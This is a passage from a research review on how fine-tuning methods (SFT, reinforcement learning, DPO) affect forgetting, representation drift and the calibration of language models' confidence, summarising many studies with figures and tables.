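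In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), drift in the model's internal representations tracked the rise in loss on earlier tasks when it was measured on those tasks' own inputs, but not when it was measured on general text. One method stored new learning in a memory indexed by short runs of tokens. It caused less drift on general text than LoRA did, yet it raised the loss on earlier tasks by 0.305, about as much as ordinary LoRA (0.300).

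KL measured on old tasks may not reliably predict lost abilities either. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured KL on the old benchmarks in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as *RL's Razor*. The model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL but kept more of its old abilities. This is a weak replication, because they started reinforcement learning from the SFT model rather than the original model and give no KL figures. The result is still possible in principle, since a large drift can be just a change in wording.

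### Direction of KL and choice of benchmarks

The direction of the KL divergence explains little of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used the same direction as *RL's Razor*, and the reverse direction fitted almost as well in the digit network, with an R² of 0.93.

The direction of KL may matter more for describing what training aims at. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a model that gives a share β of its probability to old behavior and the rest to new behavior. If the two don't overlap, the SFT loss on new examples is ln(1/(1 − β)) plus terms that don't depend on β. This loss is lowest when β is zero, so training removes the old behavior however well the model knew it. Minimizing reverse KL instead keeps the old behavior, but only because the paper's target already includes it. In a language model, old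 and new tasks usually come with different prompts, and losing an old behavior on new prompts does no harm unless the change spreads to the old prompts.

Drift can look almost harmless if the benchmarks test mainly skills learned in pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills the models had gained after pretraining. After training on the news stories, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 30.3% to 28.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Tasks that had gained more from post-training tended to lose more, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth.

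Reinforcement learning also seems to preserve existing abilities less well when the new task is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues used five tasks released in 2025 that were unfamiliar to their models. After training on all five, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. On-policy training stays close to the base model only if that model can already produce some right answers, and for a distant task there may be no solution close to the base model.

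### Replications and rival predictors

Some newer results agree with the original claim. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models were fine-tuned on school mathematics with a wide range of settings, and their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently once KL reached about 0.3 nats per token. In *GFT* (2026), SFT gave a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model the largest KL of the methods compared and substantially lowered its scores on general reasoning tests.

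Other papers rely on the relationship without testing it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) states it as an assumption, and *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits Shenfeld and colleagues with a bound based on old prompts, although their prediction uses new prompts. More papers therefore rely on the relationship than have tested it.

In the digit network, changes in weights or activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL did, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, also found weight change to be a poor guide, but it recommends using internal representations to rank runs. Among runs with nearly equal accuracy on one new task, the run with the smallest weight change kept 23.0% of the old performance, while the run that forgot least kept 86.2%.

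Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose predicting lost abilities from changes in circuits, the sets of attention heads that a model relies on for a task. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68% of the heads in the original model's circuit, and SFT preserved about 52%. But they identified those heads with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, and two trained models are too few to establish a predictor. A fair comparison would score all these measures on the same large set of language-model runs. *RL's Razor* reports such a comparison only for its digit network.

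### What this means for confidence

These studies judge forgetting by accuracy, reward or loss on other tasks, and none of them measures calibration. A model could pass all their accuracy tests and still become unreliable. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions, a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.95 without changing any preferred answer, a program that always picks the likelier answer will still be right 60% of the time. But KL(base‖tuned) is 0.56 nats per question, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.35. A plot of forgetting against KL would show large drift and no forgetting for this model.

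## Why are pretrained models calibrated, and which training breaks it?

The best-known early evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice tests. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities for those letters closely matched how often each option was right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models gave that option too little probability.

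OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated and the post-trained version much less so. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen calibration worsen in models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests, so the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme.

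### How a miscalibrated model could lower its loss

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, but no real model does, so this fact alone doesn't explain why imperfect models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that requires only that training removes the errors that are easy to correct. They apply it to confidence measured by sampling a model's answers and taking the share that have the most common meaning.

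Suppose a model's most common answer is right for only 60% of all the questions on which its confidence is 0.70. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.60. This reduces the average loss on these questions by 0.023 nats without adding knowledge about any particular question.

In general, if the correction multiplies those probabilities by *e* to the power *t*, then

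change in average loss = ln(1 − c + c × e^t) − a × t

where c is the confidence and a is the accuracy. When *t* is close to zero, this is roughly (c − a) × t. So if confidence and accuracy differ, a small *t* with the right sign lowers the loss, and if they are equal, no value of *t* lowers it. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind, at any level of confidence, would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call this property local loss optimality. It is local because it concerns only these simple corrections, and a model can have it while knowing very little.

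### Which steps are proved

Calibration and local loss optimality are provably equivalent for any way of grouping answers. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when it is nearly optimal in this sense. But the theorem doesn't show that pretraining produces such a model. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does, reasoning that training would already have made any improvement that was easy to learn. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports this assumption but doesn't prove it for language models.

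The other open question is when a correction counts as easy to learn. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, a language model has to adjust its probabilities starting with the first token, before it has written any answer. So it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris, though it doesn't need information about whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates throughout its response, a small extra computation can produce the corrected probabilities, but they don't prove that training would find this computation.

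The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated if they can estimate the distribution of their answers from the question alone. This prediction does not extend to models trained with a different kind of loss, or to models that work out the answer as they generate text.

### Tests on open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question. Every prompt included five solved examples, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought (written step-by-step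 reasoning).

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak base model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, calibration had improved with size.

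With a chain of thought, base models became underconfident in mathematics. If 30 of 50 sampled solutions end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers, the confidence in 42 is the share that reached it, 0.60. On GSM8K, the most common answer to such a question is almost always right, so 0.60 is too low for that answer, although it is a fair estimate of the chance that a single solution is right. Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

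To test whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues used small LoRA matrices to train five Qwen2.5 base models to state immediately the final answer that the original model would have reached, right or wrong. This was hardest to learn for chain-of-thought answers, which were also the worst calibrated. It was also hard for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which had a high calibration error. These results fit the theory, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on GSM8K, and some other effect of chain-of-thought reasoning could have produced much of the pattern.

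### Questions unlike the pretraining text

The theory strictly covers only questions from the distribution the model was trained on. Pretraining data isn't limited to trivia questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had been trained on each common kind of question. If the model can easily tell several kinds apart, it can be calibrated on all of them at once by learning a separate correction for each.

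This condition is less reassuring for distant domains. Suppose 1% of the pretraining text comes from a field of law where the model's confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.50. Correcting the error would save 0.087 nats on that text but less than 0.001 nats on average over all the pretraining text, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn a correction specific to that field. If the field is missing from the pretraining text, the correction saves nothing. The model could still be calibrated there if a correction learned on other text carries over, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

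Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised if models were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. If web pages usually repeat a misconception, a model that predicts web text well will give it a high probability. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options with letters. This may be because that format resembles exam questions, which usually appear with correct answers. If so, how closely a question resembles the pretraining text depends as much on its wording as on its subject.

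### Why calibrated models still make false statements

A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person's birthday that is missing from the model's training data. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is then calibrated, but any date it writes is almost certainly false.

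They prove a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. The limit depends mainly on the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. This share matters because it estimates how many more facts the data has missed entirely, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

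error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, W is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.20, W = 364 and N = 10 million, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042 − δ, or about 0.15 − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of the answers that the model rates above a certain threshold. It also equals the rate at which the loss changes when the probabilities of those answers are scaled up or down together. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes δ toward zero, by the same argument that Nakkiran and colleagues use.

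The limit doesn't apply to every kind of falsehood. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the proof, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause false statements about arithmetic or about facts that usually appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles.

A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would avoid these errors, but its output would no longer match the training text, so δ would be large. Eliminating invented facts therefore means giving up this kind of calibration, though not useful confidence scores. When a calibrated model invents a birthday, its confidence is low and repeated samples will differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained chat model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

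Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On these, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

### Preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base model Mistral 7B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained by SFT and the other by SFT and then DPO, a form of preference training. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse.

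The training objectives may explain why pretrained models are calibrated and why some fine-tuning breaks this. Suppose a model can't tell apart many similar yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. If the model says "yes" with probability p, its cross-entropy loss is lowest at p = 0.60. But if it gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Preference training has a similar problem. When each pair of answers is judged only once, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens, however uncertain the judgment was.

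The Mistral comparison can't separate the effect of the loss function from that of drift, because the DPO version had also been trained for longer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a closer comparison, training the same instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. The DPO result is less convincing for two of the datasets, where the rejected answer was always an empty string, because those pairs taught the model to prefer any answer to none rather than to judge which answers are right.

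In the earlier experiments on forgetting, reinforcement learning moved models much less from their starting point than SFT did. If that also held here, reinforcement learning damaged calibration more than SFT did despite moving the models less. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured drift and calibration on the same models. We would expect this result if calibration depends on what the loss rewards as well as on how far the model moves.

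Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the base model Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU, but its post-trained versions, including one trained by SFT, were significantly overconfident. Calibration on new text requires local loss optimality on that text, which overfitting can destroy. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on new text rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls, even if the loss rises. Making several passes over a small SFT dataset is more like training a classifier than like pretraining.

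### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models learn mostly from rewards for correct final answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence during this kind of training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, where its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the expected calibration error (ECE) that comes from overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already overconfident and became more so.

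The paper defines confidence as the product of a solution's token probabilities. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 0.9999, so the reported figures are probably per-token averages. If so, they mostly measure how predictable the wording was, and comparing them with accuracy exaggerates the overconfidence. Their rise during training is still good evidence of sharpening.

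A reward for accuracy alone allows a model to put all its probability on one solution but doesn't require it to, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. Ma and colleagues also argue that such a reward forces this collapse, but they prove only that the collapse earns the highest possible reward.

They also find that in an overconfident model, the parameter changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, which makes calibration worse. But their calculation omits the effect of higher accuracy itself, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 16.4% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.38.

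The improvement came from accuracy alone. A model would get an ECE of 0.38 if it claimed to be certain every time and was wrong 38% of the time, and with an AUROC of 0.51, the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward also included a Brier score for the stated confidence, accuracy was about the same, at 61.3%, and the ECE was 0.09. On other datasets, the ECE was 0.20 with the extra reward and 0.48 without it. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration if the reward depends on calibration.

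A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers well by confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B in three ways on the same mathematics problems. SFT used a larger model's correct solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. On-policy distillation used the model's own solutions but trained it to match the larger model's probability for each token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token distribution was.

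The table gives averages over four mathematics tests. The AUROC column shows how well confidence measured before the first token of reasoning predicted which problems a majority vote would solve. The last two columns show the accuracy of a vote among all sampled solutions and among only the most confident tenth.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among most confident 10% |
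|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was more confident at the start on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Reversing its confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.68. But after the models had written out their solutions, only the RL model's confidence clearly helped to pick the correct ones. Partway through a solution, the SFT model's confidence was the most useful. Abandoning low-confidence solutions early raised the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

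The paper calls all of this calibration, but it measures ranking. Two of the four tests are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, so the averages are noisy. The results still suggest that a reasoning model's confidence score means little unless we know where in the response it was taken.

### Current reasoning models

Commercial developers often withhold token probabilities, so in recent tests of their models, researchers mostly ask the model to state its confidence as a number. These tests also don't include the matching base models, so they can show whether a finished model is overconfident but not which stage of training caused it.

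The results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a person with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so post-training doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

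More reasoning didn't clearly worsen GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better), which was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Brier scores also improve when accuracy does, so this doesn't show that reasoning improved calibration itself.

Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second-best model but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, although its accuracy was only 41%.

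Newer models also vary in how well calibrated they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions with the evidence either presented cleanly or buried in other material. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. Those answers averaged 98.5% confidence but were right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

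The largest gap comes from a test on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. The model then attempted all 100. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only 9 of the 87 (10.3%), which gives an ECE of 0.513.

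Part of this gap comes from how the problems were chosen. If a model's estimates are noisy, the problems it rates most highly will include many it has overrated. Forecasting success on an unsolved problem is also different from judging an answer that has already been written. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with five of the other 70.

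## Does supervised fine-tuning on a domain make confidence less reliable?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so we might expect it to keep a model's confidence reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the widest test of this, compared twelve confidence scores before and after SFT. It covered six models, from the small 2019 model BART to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about short passages (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Across the 216 combinations of score, model and task, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) fell in 112 (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly).

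Because PRR measures discrimination, these results can't tell us whether a stated 80% still means 80%.

### Changes in ranking

The near-even split partly reflects how the scores are defined. Some, such as average token probability, rise when the model is more confident. Others, such as average token entropy, rise when it is less confident, and the study did not reverse their signs. PRR would therefore fall for roughly half of the scores whenever training improved a ranking. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 for token probability and fell by 0.638 for token entropy. Both changes mean the model's probabilities became a better guide to answer quality, because a user could reverse the entropy score.

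A single score is easier to interpret. The table gives the change in PRR for average token probability.

| Model | Translation | SQuAD | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5 | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

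By this score, ranking improved in 13 of 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. The individual figures are uncertain because they don't match a second table in the paper, which lists PRR before and after training. In that table, BART's PRR in mathematics rises from 0.000 to 0.024.

The starting point of the comparison also matters, because before SFT a model often just continues the text instead of attempting the task, so its confidence describes a different kind of output. When the researchers compared the end of training with the end of the first pass over the data, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the changes were significant. Most of the large shifts had happened by the end of the first pass, although PRR for a particular score could still drop by up to 0.290 from one pass to the next.

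The researchers called a model relatively overconfident on a single test example if its confidence rose between the first pass and the end of training while the quality of its output fell. Measured by average token log probability, Llama 3.1 8B became relatively overconfident on 51% of SQuAD examples and less confident but better on 12%. Five of the six models tended toward overconfidence. The exception was Flan-T5, which became less confident but better on 80% of translations.

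Scores based on agreement between samples seemed to err the other way, but this may be a sign error. BART's translations improved while this kind of confidence fell in 54% of cases, and the opposite happened in only 6%. The score measures disagreement, so if its sign was left unchanged here as well, the samples agreed more in those 54% of cases as the translations improved, which is what a user would want.

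Confidence also depended slightly on how closely a test example resembled the training set. For BART and Flan-T5, the only models checked for this, the PRR between confidence and similarity never exceeded 0.32, and in translation there was almost no link.

To see how the changes affect users, they fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA and tried to identify correct answers by confidence. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 combinations. With average token probability as the confidence measure, it fell from 0.687 to 0.553 for the Qwen model and rose from 0.399 to 0.517 for Gemma 2 9B, leaving both close to chance (0.5).

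### Training on what the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that familiar examples damage calibration the most and unfamiliar ones the least. This suggests that calibration doesn't get worse simply because a model moves away from its base, since unfamiliar examples should then do the most damage.

They sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them, using a method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). In the original version, the model sees each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples, and gives its most likely answer plus 16 randomly sampled ones. A question is unknown if none of these 170 answers is right, and otherwise it is known to some degree.

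Wang and colleagues then built six equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raising the share of known questions from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. After they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher the more known questions the set contained, and even 20% made it worse than none. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. The calibration result also held on two other question sets, with Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and with both full and LoRA fine-tuning.

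When Llama 3 8B was trained on known questions, its accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the model was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 at step 600, compared with 0.77 for known questions.

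Wang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly a model fits known examples, which agree with what it already predicts. Once it has fit them, more training on them only raises its confidence. This is consistent with the gradient rule from earlier.

The selection of training questions may matter just as much. In a training set of only known questions, the model's first choice is nearly always right. If training raises the model's confidence in that choice to 100%, the model is well calibrated on the training set. But if its first choice is right on only 75% of new questions, its ECE on those is 0.25. A training set of unknown questions has the opposite effect, because the model's first choice is always wrong and training lowers its confidence in that choice.

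This would also explain why deleting known examples from ordinary training sets didn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another science test, but got worse on OpenBookQA. An ordinary training set has about the same share of known questions as the test does. Deleting some known questions makes the model's first choices look less reliable than they are, which improves calibration only if something else has made the model overconfident.

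The known and unknown questions come from the same collection, so these experiments vary what the model knows rather than how unfamiliar the text looks. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that drift itself ruins calibration, because unknown answers start with lower probabilities and so produce larger gradients and probably more drift, although the study didn't measure drift. It also reports ECE only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether training on unknown questions improved the starting model's calibration or just damaged it less than training on known questions did.

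### Training on new facts

Unknown examples, which contain facts the model doesn't already know, are the ones that harm factual accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, PaLM 2-S, on short questions about separate facts, such as who founded a magazine or where a town is, using training sets of equal size made from different kinds of facts. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and after 50 passes. A fact is highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts, and maybe known if it was right with only some of them. A fact is weakly known if the most likely answer was never right but some randomly sampled answers were.

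| Facts in the training set | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, best point | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

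After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the "highly known" test facts wrong. Training on "maybe known" facts gave better results than training on "highly known" ones.

The harm comes late because models learn unknown facts slowly. At the best stopping point, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the pattern with a linear formula:

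test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or 40.1%, when the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones. It gives 36.4% when the model has learned everything.

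Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that it had reliably known. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, its final accuracy was 96%.

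Learning new facts might cause this damage by using up space that held old ones, or by giving the model a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested these ideas with invented facts. When they taught the model that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. If space or habit were the main cause, the identifiers should have done similar damage. They conclude that new facts interfere mainly with facts about similar things. This agrees with the earlier update formula, in which a change spreads to other prompts according to their similarity.

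The effect is smaller with ordinary data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 instructions from Alpaca, accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below its peak. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found more false statements after training on unknown facts, both in long answers and in instruction data. One result reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests how the errors arise. After a model learns new facts, the tokens of the new answers become much more likely even in unrelated contexts.

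### How unknown data can help calibration and harm accuracy

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model can become less accurate but better calibrated. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with a confidence of 0.95, for an ECE of 0.15. After training on facts it didn't know, it answers 60% correctly with a confidence of 0.62. Its ECE falls to 0.02, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

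The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of questions. Training on a science question that a model gets wrong can help it answer others, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, removing known examples consistently raised accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues tested facts such as the location of a town, which a model can only memorize because it can't work out one town's location from another's. They found harm once the model had memorized such facts.

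It is less clear whether memorizing facts eventually damages calibration too. *PRISM* (2026) cites work arguing that when SFT makes a model imitate answers beyond its reliable knowledge, the model learns to write such answers confidently. Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the two findings could describe different stages of training. Early on, an unknown example mostly lowers the probability of the model's wrong first choice. After many passes, the model gives the memorized answer a probability near 1, and so has been trained to be certain about obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues tracked accuracy through both stages. Recording the model's confidence on the same held-out questions would show whether calibration worsens when factual accuracy does.

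### More examples or more passes?

A larger training set usually means more training steps. *Confident in a Confidence Score* partly separates the two. With the number of passes fixed, training set size (100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples) significantly affected PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations. With the number of steps fixed at 2,500, it did so in 13. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the extra steps, but with only three runs per setting, the test could easily miss real differences.

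Keeping the number of steps equal creates another difference, because a model trained on 100 examples then sees each one twenty times as often as a model trained on 2,000 does. For a given batch size, the number of examples and the number of passes determine the number of steps, so an experiment can't change one of the three alone.

The clearest evidence about repeated passes over the training data comes from Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses between listed options instead of writing text. A support team might use it to decide which department should handle a message. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya on up to 2,818 examples written by a language model and tested it on 1,065 new ones from the same source.

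After four passes over each training set, ECE showed no steady trend as the amount of data grew. It was 6.7% with 143 examples, 9.6% with 281, 4.1% with 564 and 7.0% with all 2,818. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 86.9%. Khan and Misri then trained longer on the sets of 143 and 564 examples, to match the number of updates in training on the full set.

| Examples | Passes | Updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
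| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

With training held at about 160 updates, ECE falls from 20.6% to 7.0% as the number of different examples grows. So repeating a small dataset many times hurts calibration, though a small dataset isn't necessarily bad in itself. The extra passes barely improved accuracy, and neither gain was statistically significant.

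Each long run happened only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. The training method uses a loss designed to help calibration, then adjusts the temperature on a tenth of the training examples, which is only 14 for the smallest set. ECE still tripled, though such a small sample may have produced a poor temperature.

Wang and colleagues also trained on a small and a medium-sized version of WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to. Both versions use the same 1,267 test questions. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

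| Model | Examples | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 580 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,258 | 84.5% | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 580 | 78.4% | 19.5% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,258 | 83.9% | 15.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 580 | 74.6% | 17.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,258 | 82.1% | 16.6% | 98.7% |

With more data, ECE fell in the first two models only because accuracy rose. Their implied confidence was close to 100% with either dataset. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy and confidence rose by about the same amount, so ECE hardly changed. With either dataset, confidence scores this high would have been little help to a user deciding which answers to check.

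### When fine-tuning spreads the probabilities out

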